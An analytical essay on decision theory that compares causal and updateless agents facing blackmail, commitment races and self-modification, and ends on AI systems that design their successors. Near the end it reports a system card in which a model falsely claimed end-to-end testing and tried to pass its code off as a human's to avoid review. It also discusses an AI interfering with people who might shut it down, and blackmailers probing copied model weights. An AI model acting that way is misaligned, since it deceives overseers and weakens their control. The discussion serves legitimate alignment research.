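The proponent calls it tautologically good to commit to doing whatever "would have been good to have precommitted to", but a CDT agent would disagree. Whether a precommitment would have been good depends on its effects from some earlier time onwards, while a CDT agent deciding whether to commit today considers only effects from today onwards. At 7am it can therefore reject the part of the commitment about old snapshots, for the same reason that it declines the patch. It keeps the part that covers observers whom its new program will influence, which is Son-of-CDT.

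The discarded half has to come from somewhere else. Designers might write it into the original program, or the agent might never have been a pure causal reasoner. The proposer of the commitment dated to before the universe existed was reassured by the second possibility, reasoning that no human is a pure CDT agent, so people can simply adopt the rule and benefit.

People also lose very little by making the full commitment late. To exploit someone's earlier self, a threatener would have had to predict whether she would later make the full commitment or only the half that Son-of-CDT keeps. Hardly anyone has ever known another person well enough to predict that, though someone with a program's source code might be able to predict it for the program.

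### Which earlier self?

If an agent honours every commitment that any of its past selves would have made, an attacker has many past selves to try and needs only one that would have agreed to something stupid. Suppose the agent has been running for 100 days, and the version from each day has an independent 1% chance of being exploitable. The chance that at least one is exploitable is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

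The agent can protect itself by requiring stronger reasons before it honours a commitment, especially one that required looking far ahead. It can also consult a single past self that picks one policy for every situation, which is how updateless decision theory works. This leaves the attacker with only one target, but any mistake that past self makes affects every situation. An earlier past self has to foresee more, and its errors about how events will unfold compound.

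It isn't obvious that the agent should defer to a past self when deciding which commitments to honour. One forum writer points out that it could honour whatever commitments the Buddha would have made for it had he known its situation. Strangers might cooperate more easily if they all deferred to him, though he would sometimes put his own interests ahead of theirs. A past self stands out mainly because it is the most obvious candidate, and it also shares most of the agent's interests.

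The agent also has to decide what that past self believes. *Updatelessness* is acting on the policy that was best from an earlier standpoint, whatever one has learned since. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains it with a game called counterfactual mugging. Somebody tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, because it still uses the odds it had before the toss.

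Blackmail has the same structure. The agent that receives a demand is in the bad branch, and it refuses for the sake of the branch in which no demand comes. But the agent's prior might assign the wrong odds to the two branches or leave out other branches. An agent could reduce this risk by learning a lot before it settles on a policy, but it may feel that it has to commit sooner.

### Commitment races

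In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, she wins as long as he responds sensibly.

A *commitment race* is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself before the others, and so binds itself too early. Agents that care only about consequences tend to give way to commitments that others have already made, so each wants to commit first and to avoid learning what the others have committed to. They therefore bind themselves while they know very little. If two of them commit to incompatible demands, neither can give way, and both suffer.

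Which player commits "first" depends on whose decision takes account of whose, not on the clock. A driver who works out by reasoning alone that her opponent will never swerve is as badly placed as one who has seen him throw out his steering wheel. Soto imagines a player who notices this danger while deliberating and commits to aggression at once, in case further thought weakens her position.

A self-modifying CDT agent would naturally enter such a race, because it commits itself at 7am based on whatever it believes at the time.

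A responder can make early commitments unprofitable by refusing some of the time. Suppose a responder in the Ultimatum Game thinks an even split of the $10 is fair, and meets a proposer who has committed to keeping $6. She accepts with a probability just under five-sixths. He then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer her half. But a proposer who committed without considering such responders won't change his demand, and about one time in six they both get nothing. If the two parties have different ideas of what is fair, both can lose repeatedly. Nobody has yet worked out how to build the responder's reasoning into a general decision theory.

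Occasionally refusing to pay can deter blackmailers while adding little to an agent's expected losses. In the earlier example, the researcher releases the virus only if the code gives a chance of payment above 95%, so an agent that pays with a probability of exactly 95% deters him. If this agent meets someone who would have attacked regardless, it loses 0.95 × $100 million + 0.05 × $150 million = $102.5 million on average, compared with $150 million for an agent that always refuses. It therefore does better than an agent that always pays, unless more than about 97.6% of potential blackmailers would attack regardless.

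### An opponent who had not crossed Alice's mind

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) worry that commitment races will push early AI systems into adopting updateless policies before they have thought of everything relevant. Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and can perfectly predict how his opponent, Alice, will respond to each of his moves. An ordinary predictor dares only if he expects her to swerve in response, while a "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is.

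| | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always dares | He swerves, she gets 0 | He dares, she gets −10 |
| Alice yields to a dare | He dares, she gets −1 | He dares, she gets −1 |

The crazy type includes sane people who dare because they have misread Alice. Macé and colleagues think that in more realistic bargaining, the surprise might be an opponent who has committed to a standard of fairness that Alice never considered.

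Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring is worth −10p and yielding is worth −1, so yielding is better once p exceeds 1/10. As in the blackmail cases, the threshold is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from a fight.

If p is 5%, always daring is the better policy, with an average loss of 0.5. If the predictor dares anyway, Alice can infer that he is crazy, since an ordinary one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An agent that updated on his move would swerve and lose 1, but updateless Alice crashes and loses 10, because her willingness to crash makes ordinary predictors swerve.

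Now suppose that she has never thought of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues call the standpoint from which she becomes updateless *time 0*. At time 0 she decides to always dare and expects never to see a dare. Then she sees one and realizes that some predictors might be crazy.

A *closed-minded* Alice carries on as if she had never had the thought. She is consistent over time, but she is acting on a prior that omits something important. Sometimes she can't carry on, for example if she has just discovered a rule that forbids her next move.

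Under *open-minded updatelessness*, an updateless agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not conceived of. Alice asks what prior she now thinks she should have had at time 0 if she had known that crazy predictors were possible. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with her past actions. Macé and colleagues call this version ex-ante optimal.

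The dare brought crazy predictors to her attention, so she revises her prior to account for them, but she doesn't update on the dare as evidence that she is facing one. If her revised prior makes them 5% likely, she still dares and crashes, but she yields if it makes them 50% likely.

Open-mindedness doesn't by itself protect an agent from snapshots. The predictor moves before Alice, but Macé and colleagues let his move vary with her policy. They note that either evidential or functional decision theory could provide the rule for this. An open-minded agent that used causal counterfactuals would still treat the researcher's old copy as fixed and pay him.

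### Making Alice aware on purpose

An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors, put their probability above 1/10, and yield, he will dare her even though he is sane. Alice then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded player would have lost nothing.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and if the policies the agent then thinks best do worse against that adversary than the ones it favoured before.

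Macé and colleagues also define an *unexploitable* version of open-mindedness. Such an agent revises its policy in the same way unless that would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, it always dares. If the revised p is 50%, it loses 5 on average, whereas it would lose 1 by yielding. They show that no agent can satisfy both standards in every problem. They prefer the ex-ante optimal version and accept that an adversary will sometimes exploit it.

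The forum writer who had drawn attention to commitment races objected that this only moves the race to the level of priors. An aggressor can do something so outlandish that his victims have to start considering people like him. They revise their priors to give such people substantial weight and conclude that they should have been committed to yielding all along. Once everyone understands this, each person has a motive to do something outlandish before the others do.

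Defenders reply that the victims are no worse off than if they had been fully aware from the start. A fully aware Alice with the same prior would have yielded too, and ordinary predictors would have profited from it. On this view, other people gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know at time 0. She also no longer has to fear thinking, because she can learn of new possibilities without being stuck with a policy that ignored them.

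This is a good answer if her revised prior is sensible whoever prompted the revision. But an aggressor can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention, and under some rules for setting priors he gains by doing so. Suppose the agent in Retro Blackmail is updateless, lets the researcher's prediction vary with its policy, and divides its prior evenly among the types of blackmailer it knows about. It does best to refuse as long as the share of unconditional blackmailers, who would attack regardless, is below two-thirds. If it has heard of ordinary blackmailers and one unconditional type, that share is one-half, so it refuses. If somebody instead describes three unconditional types to it, say zealots, vandals and faulty robots, the share is three-quarters and it pays, even if the descriptions contain no evidence that such blackmailers exist.

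Macé and colleagues offer the even division only as an unrealistic illustration. They would prefer that Alice derive her prior from how evolution or a similar process shapes the opponents she might meet. They also discuss *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that tells an agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses when it adds a new one. The rule doesn't directly limit the probability of the new hypothesis, which the aggressor wants to inflate. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because discovering a new possibility can change the relative plausibility of the old ones.

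### Who chooses the prior

Alice's conduct depends heavily on her prior, so a general method for choosing one would help. Soto doubts that any method will tell an agent which facts it is safe to respond to. Responding to a fact lets the agent adapt to it, but also lets other people use that fact to steer the agent. The agent can't avoid this dilemma by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is ignoring the information.

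Defenders of updatelessness object to the suggestion that their agents fear information. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it reacts to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but says that the earlier self still has to decide which discoveries should change its later acts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and two of them may fail to coordinate however intelligent they are. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

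He also thinks that open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove the trade-off, and he looks only for partial commitments that seem safe given what we know now. A defender replied that an agent that knows of a specific danger in keeping an open mind can stop doing so, and that an agent that knows of none has no good reason to expect harm. That seems right as a guide to action, but it doesn't help an agent whose opponents know of dangers that it doesn't.

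Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in a 2024 essay because he thought that ordinary updateless agents can fail to learn. He imagines a prior that gives even odds to a world of lizards. The lizards give large rewards to any agent whose policy is to act on what it has learned, even if the agent lives on Earth. An updateless agent with this prior will always do as the lizards wish, however much evidence it gathers that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. If the agent has received a blackmailer's letter, doing as the lizards wish could mean paying.

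He considers the objection that the agent has a good reason to obey because its prior takes lizards seriously. He replies that nobody knows exactly what prior they ought to have, so they should be able to improve it as they learn more. Accordingly, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short reference entry he last edited in May 2026, uses the term for theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

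An agent might not keep such a theory. Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent might want to close its mind if staying open takes too much computation, if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents respond better to a closed mind. The last reason motivates commitment races. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would not modify their own decision procedure. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless theory.

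One critic doubts that such results can hold in general for an updateless agent that reasons evidentially. A programmer's decision to build a refusal into an AI correlates mainly with other humans' decisions, whereas the same decision made 1,000 years later by a vastly more intelligent descendant of that AI would correlate mainly with the decisions of other superintelligences. The earlier agent may not want its descendant to act on correlations that the earlier agent doesn't share. It might then restrict the descendant with something like Son-of-CDT's cutoff, even though neither agent reasons causally. Demski replies that theorems about stability will have to assume there are no such differences.

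*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025), published a year after the essay, makes a concrete proposal. In its example, an AI thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and it can find out which within three seconds of starting up. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and one full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Finding out and then making the right thing is worth 95 on average, while making rainbows regardless is worth 50, so even an updateless AI finds out first. But suppose the correct value also counts what the AI would have made if the other value had been correct. Making rainbows regardless is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while finding out is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after seeing that humans love puppies.

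Demski's remedy is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is guaranteed whatever it would get if the AI simply updated on the evidence, and the AI picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that guarantee. The AI then behaves as though it had a "fair" prior instead of its honest one, and it can no longer sacrifice one hypothesis entirely to another. Demski admits that the method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposed interests, because no policy can benefit both and the product is never above zero.

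Demski doesn't apply the method to threats, and it seems to work badly there. In Chicken, an agent that updates on a dare will swerve, so Alice is guaranteed −1 under each type of predictor when the types are treated as separate hypotheses. Always daring raises her payoff to 0 against an ordinary predictor but lowers it to −10 against a crazy one. The method therefore lets the crazy hypothesis block always daring, however improbable it is, unless Alice can make up the loss under that hypothesis in some other decision. At p = 0.1%, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.01, yet she swerves and gets −1. She could avoid this by treating both types of predictor as parts of a single hypothesis, but Demski gives no rule for how finely to divide a prior.

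## How large the remaining exposure would be

A CDT agent's *residual exposure* is what it would still lose to threats and other parties' commitments after rewriting itself as well as it could. Even people who share a view of how Son-of-CDT would behave differ greatly on the size of this loss. In a 2018 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen said he was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent causal reasoner would bring about an "existential win" if its goals were aligned with humanity's. Yudkowsky thought that an LDT agent could take nearly everything from such a reasoner and from any successor it built.

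### The $9.99 demand

Yudkowsky's example was an Ultimatum Game with $10 to divide. An LDT responder that predictably rejects every offer below $9.99 will get $9.99 from a CDT proposer, because the proposer prefers a cent to nothing. He thought LDT agents could capture almost all the gains from trade in this way, even in dealings that might have benefited both sides.

Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't work this out and replace itself with something unexploitable while no other powerful AI existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would expect a later LDT agent to ignore the attempt. The LDT agent would already have simulated the original's reasoning and found out how to exploit it, and the CDT agent does not think its choice of successor can change that result. It therefore builds a successor that also offers $9.99. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents "lose all the precommitment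 wars" and that the agents they build do too.

A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* is equally pessimistic and infers from how Son-of-CDT treats early predictors that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

But "all" is too strong. In Cohen's scenario, nobody has built the LDT agent by 7am, so it will decide later what to demand. If it bases its demand on the program it finds the CDT agent running, the CDT agent has a causal reason to install one that never offers more than $5. The LDT agent can count on $9.99 only if it bases its demand on the CDT agent's original code and would have demanded the same of any successor. It may well think this worth trying, because if it could settle for $5, demanding $9.99 has a higher expected payoff once it is just over 50% sure that the successor will give in.

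Cohen also doubted that an LDT agent could tell which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent. At least one human has reasoned causally, so every AI is created in a world that has already contained a CDT agent. Cohen asked whether a future LDT agent would offer one cent to another LDT agent because the human who built the other agent had an ancestor who reasoned causally. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, though Cohen thought it could be almost anything.

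Yudkowsky's reply that an extortionist only has to know whether the current program will pay, and not where it came from, doesn't help his case. If the extortionist learns this by recognising the algorithm, he has inspected the new program, and the CDT agent had a causal reason to install one that wouldn't pay. An LDT agent therefore has to use knowledge of the original agent to exploit its successor, so the size of the exposure depends on who has that knowledge and what they can do with it.

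### Arriving first

Cohen had a separate objection, though he admitted that relying on it would be a considerable retreat. He argued that an unbounded first AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a challenger. Even a more limited AI would count as an existential win only if it could also prevent challengers. Once developers know how to build an AI that can do this, he argued, they gain nothing further by giving it a better decision theory.

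An AI that prevented all rivals would escape most threats from later AIs on Earth, but people might already have snapshots of it. In Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the blackmailer is a human researcher who targets a share-trading program. Before an AI gained a decisive advantage, there would be a period when its makers, and perhaps competitors or thieves, had its early code and it couldn't yet stop them from using it.

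The AI also couldn't prevent rivals that already existed elsewhere. In an older forum discussion, one participant worried that alien AIs might have modified themselves to go to war with any AI descended from a CDT agent unless it surrendered 99% of its resources. Another asked how one AI could prove to another what code it was running. The first answered that a powerful enough AI might deduce the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate events up to the other AI's creation and read its code. If that worked, it would also give the aliens a snapshot of the CDT agent.

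Critics pointed out that such a simulation wouldn't show an AI which part of the universe it was in, and that quantum events appear to be truly random. The proposer thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that superintelligent AIs could infer each other's code. The scenario is too speculative to support an estimate, although a loss of 99% of everything would matter even at a low probability.

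Yudkowsky thought the first powerful AI should carry out a limited task that would stop an unaligned AI built three months later from destroying the world. In his view, a CDT agent might be safe enough for this if it reasoned only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and couldn't freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

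He still wanted the builders of a limited CDT system to understand LDT, so that they would know which lines of thought to keep the system away from. He compared them to a programmer who picks a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug. He would trust her choice more if she also understood the complicated method she had rejected.

These restrictions work better against the aliens than against the researcher, who is nearby and a plausible threat. The ban on self-modification also means that the agent keeps giving in to threateners who read its current code, whom Son-of-CDT would have deterred. The agent may still be safe, but only if its task is short and its developers keep threateners away from it.

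### Hiding the past

Another participant in the 2018 discussion objected that an LDT agent can't exploit Son-of-CDT without knowing its history. Son-of-CDT could pretend that it had always used LDT, or leave the other agent unsure. A CDT agent has good reason to try this, because its present actions affect what strangers later learn about its past.

Doubt about an AI's origin may be enough to deter a blackmailer, even if the successor can't convince him that it was always an LDT agent. On the figures in the virus case, a blackmailer who cares only about his average return will make a threat only if he thinks payment is more than 60% likely. If he meets an AI of unknown origin and thinks it will pay only if it descends from a CDT agent, he will leave it alone unless he puts the chance of that descent above 60%.

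If a refusal would cost the blackmailer $10 million instead of $150 million, he goes ahead with the threat once payment is more than 9.1% likely, so the successor needs to be much more convincing. Keeping quiet could also reveal the successor's origin. If AIs that began with LDT can prove it by publishing their early code, observers will suspect that AIs that don't publish theirs began with something else.

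Hiding also can't take back the copies of the original agent that other people already have. But a copy is useful to a blackmailer only if he can tell which current agent the original became. A successor that changed its name, machines and habits might keep him from identifying it, even if he had a perfect record of the original.

### How good the prediction must be, and what a threat costs

A prediction can matter even if it isn't very accurate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated populations of 10,000 agents that met in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some always defected, as CDT recommends, others always cooperated, and the rest used functional decision theory. Each agent received a signal about its opponent's type, and agents that scored well multiplied.

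When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, the functional agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At around 65%, the functional agents eventually took over. Topper warns that the exact figure depends on the payoffs he chose. The results are little direct evidence about blackmail, because no agent in the simulation made threats and the causal agents couldn't rewrite themselves.

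The virus case happens to give a similar figure. Suppose the researcher predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy, a. An agent that predictably refuses loses (1 − a) × $150 million on average, and one that predictably pays loses a × $100 million. Refusing is better when a exceeds 60%.

The blackmailer may need much higher accuracy than that, depending on how many targets would pay. If half would pay, accuracy just over 60% makes a threat profitable on average. If only one in ten would pay, he needs accuracy above 93%, because otherwise too many of the targets he identifies as payers are actually refusers. Snapshots are therefore least useful where payers are rare.

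The difference between CDT and LDT is largest when a refused threat costs the blackmailer a moderate amount. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refusal costs him $1,000,000 and he stands to gain only $1,000, so he has to be more than 99.9% sure of payment, and hardly any snapshot could make him that sure. If refusals cost him almost nothing, he can threaten everybody without reading any code, so an LDT agent will receive his demands too. At moderate costs, he has to choose his targets, but an imperfect prediction is good enough.

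Predicting an agent by accurate simulation may take as much computing as running the agent itself, and someone with an old snapshot also has to simulate the rewrite and everything the agent has learned since. An agent could make itself unpredictable by basing its choices on quantum randomness or obscure details of its own history. A CDT agent sees no benefit in doing this to thwart somebody with an old copy, but its ordinary experience may make it hard to predict anyway.

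### Threateners who look alike

Neither Yudkowsky nor Cohen considered an agent that faces a mixture of threateners. A simple model can show how much the mixture matters, using the losses from the virus case, where the agent loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing.

At 7am the agent expects to meet one potential blackmailer. With probability q, he is an *inspector*, who reads the new program and makes a threat only if it would be profitable. With probability 1 − q, he is a *snapshot-holder*, who relies only on old code. Let s be the chance that a snapshot-holder makes a threat. The agent can't influence s causally, so it treats s as fixed. It also can't tell which type sent a demand, so it needs one rule for both.

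| Rule | Expected loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 100q + 100(1 − q)s |
| Refuse everyone | 150(1 − q)s |

Refusing everyone is better when 100q exceeds 50(1 − q)s. The left side is what the agent saves by deterring inspectors, and the right side is the extra damage from refusing snapshot-holders. The agent should therefore refuse everyone once q is above one-third if every snapshot-holder makes a threat (s = 1), or above one-fifth if only half of them do.

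The agent adopts a general refusal because of the inspectors, and a snapshot-holder can predict this from the old code. He makes threats only when he expects payment, so he stops making them, and s falls to zero or close to it. The agent then loses nothing to either group. It never counted this deterrence as a reason to refuse snapshot-holders, but it gets the same protection as an LDT agent.

Even a smaller share of inspectors can help. At q = 20%, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the agent pays because it expects snapshot-holders to threaten it, and they threaten it because they foresee that it will pay. In the other, it expects no threats and would refuse, so snapshot-holders, foreseeing this, leave it alone. This second, better outcome is stable as long as the agent thinks s is below one-half. In Retro Blackmail, where there are no inspectors, the agent could refuse without loss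 only if it was certain that no virus would come.

The one-third threshold comes from a demand that is two-thirds of the threatened damage. When s = 1, the threshold is 1 − D/H, where D is the demand and H is the threatened damage. A blackmailer who asks for $10 million and threatens damage of $150 million will get his money unless more than 93% of potential blackmailers are inspectors.

The agent can lower the threshold by refusing only some of the time. If blackmailers care only about their average return and can read the probability in the code, the agent can deter inspectors by paying just under 60% of the time. A snapshot-holder who threatened it anyway would cost it about $120 million on average instead of $150 million. With the original figures, this policy costs less on average than paying everyone once q is above one-sixth.

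The protection disappears if the agent can tell the two groups apart. The agent then refuses inspectors and pays snapshot-holders, who foresee this and send their demands. If q is one-half, the agent loses $50 million on average, whereas an agent that had to treat everyone alike would refuse them all and lose nothing.

If the agent takes s to be 1, it expects to lose $75 million by refusing everyone and $50 million by telling the groups apart. It would therefore pay up to $25 million for a reliable way to identify snapshot-holders, even though this ability harms it. Only an agent that was certain snapshot-holders would not threaten it would see no value in the ability.

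Inspectors will try to pass as snapshot-holders, for instance by enclosing the old code with their demands. If all of them can do this without difficulty, the agent learns nothing from the enclosure and must again apply one rule to everyone. Being easy to fool helps the agent here, because it must then refuse people it would otherwise have paid.

A snapshot-holder can best prove that he made his threat without reading the agent's new program by making it before that program exists. Suppose he arranges at 6:30am for a machine to release the virus at noon unless he receives $100 million, and has the arrangement publicly recorded. If the new program didn't exist until 7am, the agent can be sure he hadn't read it. If the machine also has no way to take account of the new program, the agent pays. The people most dangerous to a CDT agent are therefore those who know it well and can visibly commit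 themselves before it modifies itself.

It is hard to say how common inspectors would be. Soares has argued that people constantly face Newcomb-like problems because they leak information about how they decide. One critic replies that much of this leakage reveals a person's present state, which the person can change. For example, a shy job candidate who resolves beforehand to be bold looks more confident in the interview. On this view, the interviewer is an inspector, and causal reasoning handles the case well enough. The critic also notes that causal reasoners can cooperate by installing programs that read each other's code. Where AIs routinely check each other's current programs, q could be high.

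But blackmailers do better by not checking, and the difference can be large. If 90% of the targets a blackmailer picks from snapshots pay, he makes an average of 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $150 million = $75 million per target. Only a very cautious blackmailer would give that up to look at the new program.

### Copies of present AI systems

Outsiders can already get something like a snapshot of many AI systems. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Moonshot AI has published the weights of models in its Kimi series. A thief who took the weights of an unpublished model could secretly do the same. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish specifications that describe how they want their models to behave.

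A blackmailer with the weights could write hundreds of versions of his demand, try them on his copy, and send whichever worked best. The researcher in the thought experiment doesn't need to do this. The results would tell the blackmailer a good deal about a target that was still running the same weights with similar instructions and information. If he exploited that target this way, he wouldn't need the argument about rewrites.

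The argument needs the predictor to infer a later version's behavior from an earlier one, and measurements on Kimi suggest that such predictions can be badly wrong. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports how the model answered when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Before a round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, it said yes in none of 20 trials. Afterwards it said yes in 18 of 20, so a forecast based on its earlier answers would have been wrong 90% of the time.

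The answers also depended on the wording. The retrained model never said yes in 20 trials when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where most people favor cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behavior in this game. Its written reasoning suggests that it came to agree with the forum as it reasoned. On another question, the model answered "CDT" 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% after, in about 1,000 samples each. Someone with a copy of either version could measure how often it gives each answer, but couldn't tell which answer it would give next.

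These answers are opinions about decision theory. A model that calls cooperation irrational might still cooperate, or refuse a blackmailer. The figures show only that training can change a model's answers in ways its earlier answers don't reveal.

Kimi also didn't choose this change. People trained it further, using rewards that nobody could have worked out from the old weights. Someone who knew the whole training procedure could have repeated it on their own copy and seen roughly what would happen, but they would have needed far more than the weights. If developers trained a model to refuse blackmail in this way, the change would be like the patch that programmers install on a whim. A blackmailer can't foresee that patch, and even an LDT agent would rather not have it.

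A specification could in principle be more useful to a blackmailer than weights, since he can predict a consistent CDT agent without simulating it. He could learn most of what he needs from a published statement that an AI chooses its own rewrites by their causal consequences. Kimi's mixed answers suggest that no such statement would be true of it. An AI that reliably applied one decision theory and chose its own rewrites would be easier to predict from an old description.

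## AI systems that design their successors

A CDT agent that builds a separate AI and puts it in charge ends up with Son-of-CDT, just as it would if it edited its own code, because the calculation doesn't depend on which machine runs the new program or whether anyone would call it the same agent.

Building a successor differs from self-modification only if the old agent keeps something worth extorting. Suppose the old agent builds a successor that refuses blackmailers, but keeps control of an account holding $100 million. A blackmailer can send his demand to the old agent, which pays as before. The old agent gets the full benefit of rewriting itself only if it transfers everything a blackmailer might demand to the successor.

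Human designers who accept CDT would also seldom have reason to build an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers can therefore agree about which kind of AI to build even if they disagree about what to do in the problem themselves.

Successors are also the more realistic case, because developers improve language models largely by training new ones, and current models help with the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 9, 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports that the training data included text generated by other models. It also reports that Anthropic staff used Mythos 5 to translate prompts for safety evaluations, harden an evaluation pipeline and investigate a new way of steering a model.

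Anthropic nonetheless judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and reported that outside testing by the evaluation organisation METR was consistent with this. The model's failures included falsely reporting that it had tested some work end to end, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These are Anthropic's judgments of its own product. The model was working under supervision, and it did not decide how its successor would reason in any of the examples.

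If a later model did have that influence, its successor could get a decision theory in several ways. The model might use its current theory to calculate which program would do best, or it might reflect on which theory is correct. The successor might also pick up a decision theory from training that nobody designed to instill one. The argument about snapshots applies directly to the first case, but the successor might not have the weakness if its theory comes from reflection or training.

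### Would intelligent agents converge?

The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, expected someone to build a "seed AI" that would improve itself by replacing its flawed components one after another. A recent online discussion began by asking why the institute's researchers thought they had to solve decision theory first, since a clever seed AI would presumably notice that its decision theory made it exploitable and replace it.

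An AI can find many of its faults by looking at results. If a sorting routine puts a list in the wrong order, the AI can see that it needs a better one. A CDT agent can see its losses to snapshot-holders just as clearly, but it doesn't blame its decision theory for them. Yudkowsky remarked in 2018 that decision theory has more than one fixed point, and that CDT develops into Son-of-CDT, not functional decision theory. He compared this to goals, which an AI also won't necessarily get right just by becoming more capable.

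One participant in the discussion concluded that decision theories are probably more like values than empirical beliefs, so sufficiently intelligent beings need not end up with the same one. For example, a CDT agent and an evidential agent would rewrite themselves to follow different decision theories.

Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether more intelligent agents wouldn't reliably cooperate with their copies. The answer was that CDT agents will rewrite themselves to cooperate with their copies only where the rewrite can causally affect those copies.

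The second participant accepted this limit and compared decision theories to probability. Two people who reason correctly from evidence can still disagree forever, since someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. But people with less extreme starting points tend to converge. Decision theories might similarly fall into broad classes, and perhaps all the minds that anyone builds will belong to one class. The participant was unsure of this guess because nobody has studied the question much.

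CDT and LDT agents already agree on the facts about people who hold old snapshots, so more evidence can't settle their disagreement over how to respond to those people's threats. A more intelligent CDT agent will estimate its losses to the researcher more precisely and still decline the patch. Convergence therefore depends on whether real AIs would follow CDT strictly enough to behave this way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, states that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". It credits the point to Cooper et al. and offers no argument of its own. It also asks how the incentives of future AIs might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

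The statement is true of an agent that uses CDT to judge whether to keep CDT's treatment of old snapshots. It is much less certain for an agent that can ask whether CDT is the right standard. Such an agent would still have trouble checking its answer, because a decision theory partly determines what counts as a mistake, and no experiment can show that an agent has the wrong one.

### When an agent trusts its successor

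An agent that was satisfied with its decision theory would not want to build anything different. In 2025 Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, tried to work out when an agent would be satisfied in this way. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The second agent may be the first at a later time, or a separate successor. The definition also covers people deciding whether to leave an AI alone, and an AI deciding whether to interfere with the people who might shut it down.

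CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, but updateless decision theory (UDT) does better. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent compares every possible policy π and chooses

π* = argmax E[u | the agent's policy is π]

where u is utility and the expectation uses the agent's prior, not its current beliefs.

A self-modification is an action that forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. For each policy that contains self-modifications, Demski and his co-authors construct another with the same outward behavior, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then responds as the modification would have made it respond. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. The two policies are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

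The three find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single computation and so has no later self to trust. A real AI could not list in advance everything a more capable successor would do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had therefore proposed the Vingean Principle, under which a useful theorem about trust must allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's actions.

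An earlier version of the theory, UDT 1.0, is closer to this. An agent using it chooses one response at a time and may be unsure what it will do on other occasions, so it can choose badly. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press, though it is told which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Let x be its probability that it presses red on the other occasion. Red is then worth $5 × x and green is worth $10 × (1 − x), so it presses red if x is above two-thirds. An agent that presses red for this reason misses the $10, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1.

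Demski and his co-authors have to assume there are no such traps to prove that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification, even though it doesn't know which actions it will later take. The proof's other assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must know how good its best later action will be without knowing what that action is. They compare the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

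The theorems show that an updateless agent can lack any incentive to change its decision theory, but that doesn't make it safe. The expected utilities are all the agent's own, and a program with a 7am cutoff likewise has no incentive to build a successor without the cutoff. The theorems also assume fairness, which excludes anyone who would punish an agent for how it reasons.

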